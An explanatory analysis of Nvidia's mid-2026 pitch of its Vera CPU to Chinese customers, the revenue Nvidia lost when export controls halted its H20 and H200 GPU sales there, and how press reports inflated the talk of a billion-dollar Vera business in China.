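# Nvidia's Vera CPU in China: the revenue at stake and the market reaction in June 2026

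## What did Nvidia offer Chinese customers in June 2026?

In June 2026, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers Vera, a central processing unit (CPU), which is the general-purpose processor that runs programs and coordinates a server's other chips. Reuters reported the offer on 12 June in *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients, sources say*. Nvidia is an American chip designer and was then the most valuable company in the world. It earns most of its money in data centres, where a different kind of chip, its graphics processing units (GPUs), does most of the computation in training and running AI models.

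Nvidia's sales of AI GPUs to China had stopped by June 2026. US export controls kept its stronger chips out. In February 2026 the US government began to license small shipments of one of them, the H200, but Chinese officials withheld their own approval. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter to 26 April, the company had earned nothing under the H200 licences and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in.

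### What CPUs and GPUs do in an AI data centre

Running an AI model is mostly a matter of multiplying large matrices, which breaks up into many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. GPUs suit this work because engineers first built them to draw three-dimensional graphics, which also means doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. A GPU has thousands of the relevant arithmetic units, while a CPU has tens. Wong and Patel (2026), in *CPUs are Back*, a market survey for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the resulting gap in performance and efficiency at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

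CPUs are better than GPUs at code with many branches, where the result of one step determines the next. Every GPU server also needs at least one CPU, called the head node, to manage the GPUs and supply them with data. One such CPU usually serves two or four GPUs.

The head node does little of the work of running a chatbot. According to Quartz (2026), the CPU turns the user's text into tokens (the word fragments that a language model works with), passes them to the GPU and turns the answer back into text, while the GPU does perhaps 90% of the work. So CPU makers gained little from the first years of the AI boom. Wong and Patel write that server CPU revenue stayed roughly flat from 2023 while the big cloud companies spent their money on GPUs.

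### Why AI agents raise demand for CPUs

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, running code and calling other software (its "tools"). Nvidia gives a small example in a technical blog post about Vera. The model, on the GPU, generates a command to compile and run a short program. The CPU executes the command and returns the output, here the words "Hello, world!" and a code for success. That output becomes part of the model's next prompt, and the GPU generates the next step. The cycle repeats until the task is done.

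Besides running the tools, the CPU has other work to do. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) also assigns it document retrieval, prompt assembly, policy checks and the validation of results, leaving the GPU with only the model's inference. The CPU can run tools while the GPU generates a plan if the system is well organised, but poor organisation leaves expensive GPUs waiting.

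The CPU's share of the running time depends heavily on the task. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five agent systems on two machines, one with an H200 and one with a weaker Nvidia GPU. One system answered questions by searching a 115-gigabyte document collection on the CPU, which took 81–83% of the response time with the weaker GPU and up to 89% with the H200. In another system, which solved mathematics problems using an online calculation service, the model itself took about 88% of the time with the weaker GPU and 77% with the H200. A coding agent fell in between, spending 25% or 38% of its time executing code with the weaker GPU, depending on the test set, and up to 65% with the H200.

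The coding result shows the mechanism most clearly. A faster GPU shortens the model's part of the job but not the CPU's, so the CPU accounts for a larger share of the delay with each faster generation of GPUs. I would rely less on the exact percentages.

Two of the five authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs. The team tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model spends longer on the GPU, which lowers the CPU's share of the total time.

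Training also adds to the demand for CPUs. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying actions and receiving a score for each. Scoring coding and mathematics tasks requires compiling and running huge numbers of programs in parallel on CPUs. Wong and Patel point to Fairwater, a group of Microsoft data centres for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster.

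In *The Great Rebalance*, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce forecasts that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AI data centres will rise further, from one CPU for every four to eight GPUs to one for every one or two where agents are the main workload. TrendForce cites an estimate by Arm, the British chip designer, that agents will quadruple the number of CPU cores a data centre needs per gigawatt. Arm had a commercial interest in that estimate because it launched its own server CPU in March 2026.

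CPUs were already in short supply in early 2026, including in China. Intel warned its Chinese customers of waits of up to six months for some server models, Quartz reported, and server CPU prices in China rose by more than 10%.

### The Vera chip and the forms in which Nvidia sells it

Nvidia first showed Vera in 2025 as half of a module called the Vera Rubin superchip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China*. The other half is Rubin, its new GPU. Nvidia launched the CPU as a standalone product at its San Jose conference on 16 March 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). By then, it had shipped nearly 2.5 million of Vera's predecessor, Grace, and Meta was already using Nvidia CPUs at scale for work that needs no GPU.

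Vera has 88 cores, each of which can run two tasks at once, for a total of 176. Its core count is low for a 2026 server CPU. TrendForce lists models from Intel and AMD with 256 or 288 cores. Nvidia argues that each step of an AI agent's work has to wait for the one before it, so single-core speed matters more than in ordinary cloud computing, where providers aim to rent out as many cores as possible. The company claims that Vera finishes agent tasks up to 1.8 times as fast as rival chips.

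Nvidia designed the cores, called Olympus, itself, and its datasheet describes them as compatible with version 9.2 of the Arm architecture. An architecture is the set of basic instructions that a processor can execute. Intel and AMD, which have long dominated the server market, use a different one called x86. A program compiled for x86 does not run directly on an Arm chip, so its owner has to recompile and retest it.

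Customers can buy Vera in three main forms:

| Form | Vera CPUs | CPU cores | Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with one or two processors | 1 or 2 | 88 or 176 | none |
| Vera CPU rack | 256 | 22,528 | none |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 36 | 3,168 | 72 |

The small servers come from manufacturers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, and can run with air cooling in an ordinary data centre. The 256-processor rack needs liquid cooling. Nvidia intends it to stand near GPU racks and provide more than 22,500 separate environments at once, about one per core, for agents to run their code in. In the NVL72, which Nvidia (2026) described in another release of 16 March, Vera has the older role of head node, with one CPU for every two Rubin GPUs. Nvidia also builds Vera into a storage system, and in November 2026 it added a rack-scale version for scientific computing.

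Sales of the first two forms are standalone sales, meaning Vera is sold in CPU-only servers or racks. These were the sales that mattered for China, because an NVL72 is mainly a GPU system and the United States controls GPU exports far more tightly than CPU exports.

Nvidia had publicly announced full production of Vera twice before the China story appeared. In the first announcement, in March, it said systems from its partners were due in the second half of the year. On 31 May, at an event in Taipei, Nvidia (2026) called the chip "now in full production" and promised systems "starting this fall".

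### The Reuters report of 12 June

Nvidia told Chinese clients that they could begin ordering Vera CPUs and that the chips could be available as soon as August, according to three people familiar with the matter. They spoke to Reuters anonymously because the discussions were private. Nvidia declined to comment. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies, did not respond to Reuters' questions.

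The rest of the Reuters story had less support. A single source said that an unnamed major Chinese cloud company planned to order Vera servers for a trial and then decide whether to buy more. The claim that Chinese clients would at first install the chips only in their data centres abroad also came from one source. Another source doubted that the early interest would lead to large-scale use, partly because of software compatibility. Reuters reported no completed order. Tom's Hardware, retelling the story the same day, wrote that Chinese cloud companies were already testing the servers, although Reuters had reported only a plan for a trial.

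Alibaba and ByteDance had been publicly linked with Vera for three months. In its launch release, Nvidia listed both among the customers working with it to deploy the chip and among the cloud providers planning to deploy it, but did not mention orders. By 31 May, Nvidia had softened its wording slightly and wrote of customers "exploring" Vera. Its list still included ByteDance but no longer included Alibaba or Meta. Nvidia gave no reason for either omission, so Alibaba's absence is not good evidence that it had lost interest.

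Reuters added in June that Chinese companies could order Vera and might receive it as soon as August. Both details are plausible, because three people gave the same account and it fits what Nvidia had already announced. August is somewhat earlier than the autumn date Nvidia had given in Taipei, and Tom's Hardware took this to mean that Chinese buyers were near the front of the queue. That is a lot to infer from the words "as soon as", because August was only the earliest date on offer and Reuters did not report what Nvidia had told customers elsewhere.

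Sales of any Vera chips delivered in August would fall in the third quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027, which ran from 27 July to 25 October 2026. The second-quarter results that Nvidia (2026) published on 26 August did not include them, because those results covered only the period up to 26 July.

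## How much revenue did Nvidia lose when its GPU sales to China stopped?

Nvidia lost roughly $18 billion a year in sales when its AI GPU business in China stopped, based on projecting one quarter's sales over a full year. In the three months to 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a GPU it had weakened to meet US export rules for China. In the same quarter of 2026, it shipped no data centre GPUs of that generation to China. Including orders that Nvidia said it could not fill, the loss was closer to $30 billion a year.

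Nvidia's total revenue still rose by 65% in fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, because sales elsewhere grew by far more than sales to China fell.

### China revenue from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026

The figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to the accounts in its annual report. They cover sales to customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Year ended | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share |
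|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 January 2024 | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20.2% |
| 2025 | 26 January 2025 | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19.2% |
| 2026 | 25 January 2026 | $19.7bn | $215.9bn | 9.1% |

China revenue doubled in fiscal 2025 even though US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country. In August 2022, the US government announced that Nvidia would need an export licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department to sell a controlled product to a given buyer or country, to sell China the A100 and H100, then its leading AI GPUs. In October 2023, the government extended the requirement to more chips, including the A800 and H800. The H20 stayed below the new limits, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Sales to the rest of the world also more than doubled in fiscal 2025, so China's share of Nvidia's revenue barely changed.

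In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, or 21%. That drop understates the effect of the freeze, because the year began ten weeks before the US government restricted the H20. Nvidia earned $9.7 billion from Chinese customers in the first quarter, almost half of the year's total. It earned $10.0 billion over the other three quarters, an average of $3.3 billion each.

### Why other figures for the same year are lower

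Voronoi (2025), a data visualisation site, put Nvidia's China revenue for fiscal 2025 at $17.1 billion, or 13.1% of the total, which is $8 billion less than the figure in the table. Both figures come from Nvidia, which changed its method of calculation in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

Nvidia used to assign each sale to the place where it sent the bill, even if the eventual buyer was somewhere else. It now assigns the sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters. For example, a sale to a Chinese internet company through its Singapore subsidiary used to count as Singaporean but now counts as Chinese. Nvidia also recalculated its figures for earlier years, and considers the new method a better measure of where its revenue comes from.

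Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue by billing location, more than China did. But shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, because customers mostly used the city for centralised invoicing, according to Voronoi. By customer headquarters, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for only $4.4 billion. Switching from billing location to headquarters raised the US figure by about $16 billion, China's by $8 billion and Taiwan's by $3 billion.

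The headquarters method has gaps too. It considers only companies that buy directly from Nvidia, but many data centre owners buy their servers from a manufacturer. Nvidia chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer puts into servers for a Chinese cloud company count as Taiwanese revenue, while those that a Chinese manufacturer puts into servers for a European bank count as Chinese revenue.

Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. It does not break down the other 24%, which was at most about $10 billion, since Taiwanese customers spent $42.3 billion on all Nvidia products that year. An unknown part of that 24% may have come from end customers in China.

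Customer headquarters is still the better basis for a comparison with Vera, because one of Reuters' sources expected Chinese clients to install their first Vera chips in data centres abroad. If those clients bought directly from Nvidia, the headquarters method would count the sales as Chinese, whereas the billing method could have placed them in Singapore or elsewhere.

### What Nvidia still sold to China

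In the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia earned $4.55 billion from customers based in China, or 5.6% of its total revenue, down from $9.66 billion, or 21.9%, a year earlier. The loss of H20 sales accounts for about 90% of the $5.1 billion drop. China revenue did not fall to zero when AI GPU sales did because it covers everything Nvidia sells to Chinese customers.

Much of Nvidia's remaining revenue from China came from products outside the export controls, which Nvidia says include gaming and workstation GPUs. At the April 2026 rate, Chinese customers were spending about $18 billion a year on Nvidia products, which is coincidentally roughly the yearly value of the lost H20 sales.

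Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. He was speaking only of AI chips for data centres. Nvidia's other business in China still brought in billions of dollars a quarter. The company's accounts are consistent with the zero for data-centre AI chips, and Nvidia described itself in its filing for the April 2026 quarter as "effectively foreclosed" from that market. The 95% is harder to check because Nvidia does not publish its share of the Chinese market.

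### The H20 freeze of 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. It said the requirement addressed the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

The rule also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Nvidia therefore could not avoid the rule by renaming the H20 or changing a minor feature. On its May 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said it had no approved replacement.

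The first cost to appear in Nvidia's accounts was a write-down on H20 chips in stock and on commitments to buy more parts from suppliers. Nvidia had designed the H20 primarily for China, so much of this was suddenly worth little. In a regulatory filing that April, Nvidia (2025) warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. In its results on 28 May, Nvidia (2025) booked $4.54 billion, almost $1 billion below that maximum.

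The write-down cut Nvidia's profit but not its revenue. Adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 61.0% for the quarter and would have been 71.3% without the write-down. The write-down reduced adjusted net income by about $3.7 billion after tax.

Nvidia later reversed a small part of the charge. Companies can do this if they sell the written-down inventory or settle with suppliers for less than expected. Nvidia (2025) recorded a net H20 release of $180 million in the quarter to July 2025 and an insignificant amount in the next quarter, which left a net charge of about $4.4 billion.

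Nvidia reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion in the same quarter. It forecast total revenue of $45.0 billion for the following quarter, to 27 July 2025, and said this reflected a loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 sales. The missed sales come to about $10.5 billion in less than four months.

By these numbers, the yearly loss would be higher than the $18 billion projected from actual sales. With the missed shipments, H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter would have been $7.1 billion, or $28 billion a year. The $8.0 billion that Nvidia expected to miss in the next quarter equals $32 billion a year. Both projections may be too high. Chinese companies had seen Washington tighten its rules in 2022 and 2023, so some may have ordered early in case it did so again. If so, demand would have dropped later even without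 a licence requirement.

In August 2025, the US government began granting licences for some H20 sales to selected Chinese customers. US officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they never published a regulation to that effect. The licences restored little of the lost revenue. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, around 1% of their level in the quarter to April. In its annual report, Nvidia put its total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, as much as it had earned from the chip in a single day before the freeze.

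By then, US permission was no longer the only obstacle, because the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's data centre chips.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is a Hopper-generation GPU like the H20, but Nvidia had not weakened it for the Chinese market.

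The government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The licence terms require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection before Nvidia can ship them to the customer, and the tariff is due when they enter the country. Nvidia warned investors that it might not be able to pass the cost on to customers.

Nvidia could therefore keep much less of each dollar of H200 revenue than of other revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, about its average in early 2026, it would normally keep $75 million of $100 million in H200 sales after production costs. If the tariff applied to the full price and Nvidia paid all of it, $50 million would be left, a third less.

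In February 2026, Washington began licensing small shipments to specific customers. According to press reports in March, Nvidia had received orders from China and was restarting production of the H200. By June, about ten Chinese companies had clearance from Washington to buy the chip, but Nvidia still lacked Beijing's approval and had not delivered any.

Nvidia did not include these sales in its forecasts. In February 2026, it predicted revenue of $78.0 billion for the quarter to April and said it was assuming no revenue from China for data centre compute, which means processors rather than networking equipment. It made the same assumption in May for the quarter to July, although it had held H200 licences for three months by then.

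Nvidia may have expected some sales to China even though it left them out of its forecast. Companies have good reason to leave out uncertain sales, because investors punish a missed target more than they reward a cautious one. The caution was justified, since Nvidia made no H200 sales to China in the quarter to April. Its revenue for the quarter still beat the forecast, at $81.6 billion.

### Why the loss figures cannot be added together

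Press reports on Nvidia's losses in China have used several large figures that measure different things. The largest is Huang's estimate that the Chinese market for AI chips would be worth about $50 billion a year. He cited it in May 2025 while arguing publicly that the export controls hurt American companies.

| Measure | Amount | Kind of figure | Overlap with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 revenue once earned and now gone | $4.6bn a quarter, or about $18bn a year | The quarterly amount is an accounting fact; the yearly amount is a projection | The year after April 2025 includes months in which Nvidia also counted missed orders |
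| H20 write-down | $4.5bn, once | Accounting fact | It is the cost of chips and parts meant for sales that Nvidia then missed |
| Missed H20 orders | $2.5bn and $8.0bn, in two successive quarters | Company estimates | They are part of the same lost business as the H20 revenue |
| Chinese market for AI chips | $50bn a year | Forecast by an interested party | It includes whatever Nvidia would have sold |

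Adding all the figures in the table would give a loss of about $83 billion, more than three times Nvidia's revenue from all its Chinese customers in fiscal 2025.

The least obvious overlap is between the write-down and the missed orders. A hypothetical chip that costs $40 to make and sells for $100 earns Nvidia a $60 profit. If a new rule makes the chip unsaleable, Nvidia has no revenue and writes off the $40, so it loses $40 instead. The difference is $100, the same as the missed revenue. Adding the $40 write-down to that $100 would count the production cost twice.

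This may not hold for all of the $4.5 billion, because Nvidia has not said how much of the written-down stock was meant for the $10.5 billion of missed orders. Some of it may have been for later quarters. The write-down would still reflect the cost of stock that Nvidia failed to sell, so it would overlap with any estimate of lost sales over a longer period.

The figures also differ in reliability. The $4.6 billion is the most reliable because it records sales that Nvidia made. The write-down is also an accounting fact, but its size depends on management's judgement of what the inventory was still worth, which is why Nvidia could reverse some of it a quarter later. The $2.5 billion appears to rest on orders that Nvidia was ready to ship. The $8.0 billion is less certain because the quarter it covers had barely begun when Nvidia published the number.

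Huang's $50 billion is the size of the whole market, and Nvidia's sales would be only the part it won. Nvidia's revenue from China for all products was $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025, half of his estimate. Even the company's own forecast of missed H20 sales implies only $32 billion a year. To earn $50 billion, Nvidia would have needed a growing market, permission to sell better chips than the H20 and very little competition from Chinese suppliers.

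The estimate is better read as an upper limit on the revenue at stake than as revenue that Nvidia lost. A high number helped Huang's case for looser controls, and he did not publish a calculation that others could check. The estimate may still have been a reasonable measure of demand, because AI spending was growing quickly and Nvidia knew its Chinese customers' plans better than almost anyone outside China.

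### The loss compared with Nvidia's growth

These sums are large, but they hardly show in Nvidia's total revenue because its other business grew so fast. The table compares the changes, calculated from the company's revenue figures by location of customer headquarters.

| | Fiscal 2026 against fiscal 2025 | Quarter to April 2026 against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| China | −$5.4bn (−21%) | −$5.1bn (−53%) |
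| Rest of the world | +$90.8bn (+86%) | +$42.7bn (+124%) |
| Total | +$85.4bn (+65%) | +$37.6bn (+85%) |

For every dollar of revenue that Nvidia lost in China in fiscal 2026, it gained about $17 elsewhere. Most of the gain came from customers headquartered in the United States, whose spending rose from $77.5 billion to $149.6 billion.

The lost H20 business also became smaller relative to the company. In the quarter to April 2025, the chip brought in $4.6 billion, about 10% of Nvidia's revenue. A year later, the same amount would have been less than 6% of revenue. It was about a third of the $13.5 billion increase in Nvidia's revenue between the January and April quarters of 2026, and Nvidia reported still higher revenue in August.

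However, comparing the loss with growth elsewhere takes China's past revenue as the baseline, and sales there would probably have grown too. If China had still made up 19.2% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, with sales elsewhere unchanged, Chinese customers would have spent about $47 billion instead of $19.7 billion. That $27 billion shortfall is close to the yearly loss implied by the missed H20 orders.

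But Nvidia might not have been able to add that $27 billion to its other sales, because its production was limited. In November 2025, Huang described its GPUs for cloud companies as "sold out". With more demand from China, Nvidia would have had to divide scarce manufacturing capacity and memory chips among more customers. Some of the capacity no longer used for the H20 probably went into GPUs for buyers in other countries. To that extent, the freeze reduced Nvidia's total revenue by less than it reduced its China revenue.

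The H20s that Nvidia had already built were an exception, because it had few other buyers for them, which led to the write-down. Nvidia may also lose sales in the longer term, which its revenue figures do not yet show. It argues that its absence from China has helped competitors gain more developers and customers, which they can use to challenge it in other countries. Nvidia has an interest in persuading Washington of this, but the argument is plausible. Chinese cloud companies that cannot buy Nvidia's GPUs have to adapt their software to other chips, and the more of that work they finish, the less reason they have to return to Nvidia.

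## Where did the talk of a billion-dollar business come from?

The talk of a billion-dollar business probably goes back to a remark that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made in March 2026 about the company's worldwide sales of standalone CPUs. Reuters cited the remark on 12 June in its story about Vera in China. The same day, a German financial news site wrote, in a passage about China, that Nvidia was hoping for a business worth billions. Neither Huang's remark nor the Reuters story gave a figure for Vera sales in China.

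Reuters also mentioned Nvidia's forecast of $20 billion in Vera revenue for fiscal 2027, which is a worldwide figure too. It is close to the $18 billion a year that Nvidia had lost in H20 sales, so anyone who mistook it for a China forecast would have concluded that Vera could make up for the whole loss.

### The German report

wallstreetONLINE's *Nvidia startet neue Offensive in China* (2026) appeared at 9:59 a.m. on 12 June. Its summary has three points: Nvidia was already promoting Vera in China, the first customers were testing it, and "der Konzern hofft auf ein Milliardengeschäft" (the company hopes for a business worth billions). The summary gives no amount for China and names no source.

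All three points resemble parts of the Reuters story, so Reuters is the likely origin. The second point makes the same error as the Tom's Hardware article, which described a planned trial as already under way.

*Milliarde* is German for billion, and a *Geschäft* can be a single deal or a whole line of business, so *Milliardengeschäft* can describe either one if it is worth about a billion or more. The word gives a rough scale but not the amount and period that a forecast needs. It could apply to a product that earns $1 billion over five years or to one that earns $50 billion a year.

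The German sentence about a business worth billions also does not specify where Nvidia would earn the money. Readers would naturally assume China, because the rest of the summary is about Chinese customers.

### Huang's remark in March

Huang presented Vera at Nvidia's San Jose conference on 16 March. According to Nvidia's (2026) transcript, he said the company had never expected to sell CPUs on their own but was now selling a lot of them, and that this was "already for sure going to be a multi-billion dollar business for us". He did not mention China in that part of the speech.

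He was also talking about standalone CPUs in general. Vera systems were not due until the second half of the year, so the CPUs Nvidia was already selling in March were presumably mostly the older Grace chips.

Reuters shortened this to say that Huang expected Vera to become Nvidia's next multibillion-dollar business. The summary is reasonable, but readers of an article about Chinese clients could easily mistake it for a statement about China. Other outlets then retold the Reuters version. Brandsit's *Nvidia is launching the Vera processor on the Chinese market* presented the remark as a sign of Nvidia's ambitions for the new segment, then immediately discussed its chances in China.

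wallstreetONLINE's German summary differed from Huang's claim in two ways. It wrote of a hope, although Huang had said "for sure", and it appeared to be about China, although he had been speaking about customers everywhere.

The Next Web's *Nvidia's Vera CPU is its side door back into China* was more cautious. It described the planned trial under the heading "Interest, but not adoption" and warned that large deployments were not guaranteed.

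### The $20 billion forecast

Nvidia had given investors a more exact figure three weeks before the Reuters story. On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". Companies use "visibility" for sales they expect based on orders and customers' plans, which is a weaker claim than having signed contracts for the full amount.

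heise's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* compared the forecast with the 2025 server hardware revenue of the two established suppliers, Intel (about $16.9 billion) and AMD (about $16.6 billion, including AI accelerators). Nvidia expected to earn more from CPUs in Vera's first year than either rival had earned from its whole server business the year before. It had little time to do so, because it had promised Vera systems from the autumn and its financial year ended in January. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* called it a "legitimate open question" whether the revenue would arrive that quickly.

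It is less clear which CPUs the $20 billion covers. Nvidia used different wording at different times, including on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August:

| Date | Speaker or outlet | Wording | Apparent scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Kress, prepared remarks | "nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year" | Possibly all Nvidia CPUs |
| 20 May | Huang, answering an analyst | "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU" | Only CPUs sold without GPUs |
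| 12 June | Reuters | $20 billion from Vera chip sales by the end of January | Vera, in unspecified forms |
| 26 August | Kress, prepared remarks | "approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs" | Possibly all Nvidia server CPUs |

Huang's answer is the best evidence, because Vivek Arya of Bank of America had asked him whether the $20 billion referred to standalone Vera chips or included those in Vera Rubin systems. Huang listed four uses of Vera (alongside Rubin GPUs, on its own, in storage systems and in security systems) and repeated that the $20 billion was for standalone chips.

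Later in the call, he said Nvidia had also left standalone Vera out of its forecast of $1 trillion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin platforms between 2025 and 2027. He expected standalone Vera to be the second-largest source of revenue on top of that $1 trillion. This fits his earlier answer, since it shows Nvidia was planning for standalone CPUs as a separate business.

Kress's "total" may have meant standalone Grace and Vera chips together. In that case Vera alone would account for less than $20 billion, possibly by several billion, and Reuters would have been slightly wrong to attribute the whole sum to it. Nvidia reported in August that it had earned more than $5 billion from Grace over the previous twelve months, though Kress did not say how much of that came from standalone sales.

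In August she also spoke of demand, without giving a period, whereas in May she had spoken of revenue this year. Nvidia was short of supply, so demand could exceed sales. But she did not withdraw the May forecast, and she said she expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

### If the forecast included chips in Vera Rubin systems

If Huang was wrong about the scope, the $20 billion forecast would be a poorer guide to sales in China, where Nvidia could offer only standalone Vera. Sales there could not add to whatever part of the forecast came from chips inside those systems.

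That part could be large. Huang said on the May call that Nvidia would sell millions of Rubin GPUs, with one Vera for every two GPUs. Nvidia does not publish the price it assigns to a Vera inside a system, but SemiAnalysis, which Reuters cited, put the price of one chip at "well north" of $20,000 before bulk discounts. At $20,000 each, the 500,000 Veras sold with every million GPUs would account for $10 billion, or half of the forecast. The share would be smaller if Nvidia assigns a much lower price to CPUs that it sells with GPUs.

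In this example, a customer group that bought 5% of Nvidia's standalone CPUs would spend $500 million a year instead of $1 billion. The $20 billion would also include less new business, because Nvidia had already counted the chips in Vera Rubin systems towards its $1 trillion.

The $20 billion CPU forecast is easy to confuse with a similar figure Nvidia reported later. According to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November results, Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. That figure covers three months of sales of a platform whose main component is the GPU, so it does not confirm the CPU forecast.

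### The $200 billion market

The largest number in the discussion is an estimate of market size. Kress told investors in May that Vera opened up "a brand new $200 billion TAM" for Nvidia. TAM, or total addressable market, is the amount customers could spend on a type of product across all suppliers. Nvidia's revenue would be the share it won. Its $20 billion forecast is a tenth of the estimate.

Kress did not say which year the $200 billion referred to. heise took it as an annual figure, which is the usual meaning, but it is too large to describe the 2025 market. Intel and AMD together earned about $33.5 billion from server hardware that year, a sixth of Nvidia's estimate. Some large cloud companies also design their own CPUs, which adds to the total but is unlikely to close the gap. The estimate therefore depends on rapid growth. Huang expected that growth to come from AI agents and predicted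 on the call that the world would eventually have billions of them.

Three days later, on 23 May, journalists at a Taipei airport asked Huang whether the $200 billion estimate included China. He replied, "I would think so," according to Lee and Blanchard of Reuters. Their article opened with the firmer statement that his forecast included China.

His answer is weak evidence about sales. He did not say how much of the $200 billion was in China and, judging by his phrasing, he may not have had a breakdown in mind. Including a country in a market estimate does not mean a company expects to sell much there. For example, Huang had valued the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion a year, and by October 2025 he put Nvidia's share of it at zero.

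### What was known about China on 12 June

The only quantity given for China in the Reuters story was the cloud company's planned trial order of more than 300 servers, each with two Vera chips. At $20,000 per chip, the processors for 300 servers would cost $12 million, about 1% of $1 billion.

The $20 billion may not have included any sales to China. Nvidia's May outlook excluded all data centre compute revenue from China, a category that, read literally, would include CPUs. But Kress was talking about the H200 at the time, and the outlook covered a single quarter, so she may not have been thinking of Vera. Nvidia did not break down the CPU forecast by country.

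Readers could reasonably conclude on 12 June that Nvidia wanted to sell Vera in China, that some Chinese companies were interested, and that Nvidia expected large CPU sales worldwide. Sales of $1 billion in China were possible, since that would have been only 5% of the $20 billion, but nothing in the Reuters story or Nvidia's statements made that more likely than $100 million, or 0.5%.

Supporting a figure for China would have required knowing how many chips Chinese customers had committed to buy, at what price after discounts, and by when. Nvidia had not released such details even for its most prominent customers. It named Anthropic and OpenAI among Vera's first users at the start of June without disclosing prices or the number of chips they had agreed to take, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA names Anthropic and OpenAI among first users of its Vera chip*. Without order data, an estimate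 has to start from what Chinese companies spend on server CPUs and assume a share for Nvidia.

Even a reliable figure for Vera sales in China would not have shown how much they would add to Nvidia's total revenue, because Vera, like Nvidia's GPUs, was scarce enough that Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere. Huang said in May that he expected supply, including that of standalone Vera CPUs, to fall short of demand throughout the life of Vera Rubin.

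## How much could Vera sales in China have been worth?

Vera sales in China could have been worth about $275 million in their first year if the chip had won a modest share of what Chinese cloud companies spend on CPUs. If customers had stopped after their trials, the total would have been tens of millions of dollars. A billion dollars was possible, but Vera would have needed almost a fifth of those companies' CPU spending within about a year of its launch.

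Even $1 billion in Vera sales to China would have replaced less than 6% of the yearly H20 revenue that Nvidia had lost. Because Vera was scarce, Nvidia would probably have sold many of those chips elsewhere if it couldn't sell them in China.

### What a Vera processor cost

Reuters cited a price of more than $20,000 for a single Vera. It also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of around $10 million for a full rack of 256, depending on how much memory the buyer chose. That is about $39,000 per processor, nearly twice the minimum price for the chip alone.

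Memory probably accounts for much of the difference. A rack holds up to 400 terabytes, according to the server hardware site ServeTheHome, or about 1.5 terabytes per processor. Memory was expensive in 2026, and the market research firm IDC, in *Servers Market Insights*, expected prices to keep rising until at least the second half of 2027. The rack price also covers the trays, the power supply and the liquid cooling.

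For large orders, $20,000 per processor is a reasonable working figure. The list price was higher, but a cloud company buying thousands of chips would expect a discount. Nvidia would earn only the price of the chips if a manufacturer bought them and built the servers, but nearly twice as much per processor if it sold complete racks and kept the whole price.

### The 300-server trial

A Chinese cloud company planned to order 300 servers for its trial. They would contain 600 Vera chips, worth about $12 million at $20,000 each and enough to fill a little over two of Nvidia's 256-processor racks.

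Official orders were to depend on the results. The $12 million was therefore for an experiment, and it is little help in estimating what the company would spend if the experiment succeeded.

Several outlets made the plan sound more advanced than it was. Tom's Hardware wrongly reported that the planned trial was already under way and listed a provider's planned order as a separate fact. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) made both mistakes two days later in *抢Intel/AMD饭碗！NVIDIA通知中国客户*. XTB's broker note *NVIDIA looks for a new path to China* (2026) mentioned reports of "initial pilot deployments". Readers of these accounts could easily count one planned order twice, as a trial in progress and as a later purchase. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Opens Vera CPU Sales to China as Early as August* (2026) kept to the original report and described a provider planning to order.

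The Reuters version is also more plausible because Nvidia was offering delivery in August at the earliest, and the trial could have started later. The Chinese company wanted two-processor servers. SemiAnalysis expected most of the first chips to go into large racks, with sales of these simpler servers picking up afterwards. The company might therefore not have had results, or placed a larger order, before Nvidia's financial year ended in January 2027.

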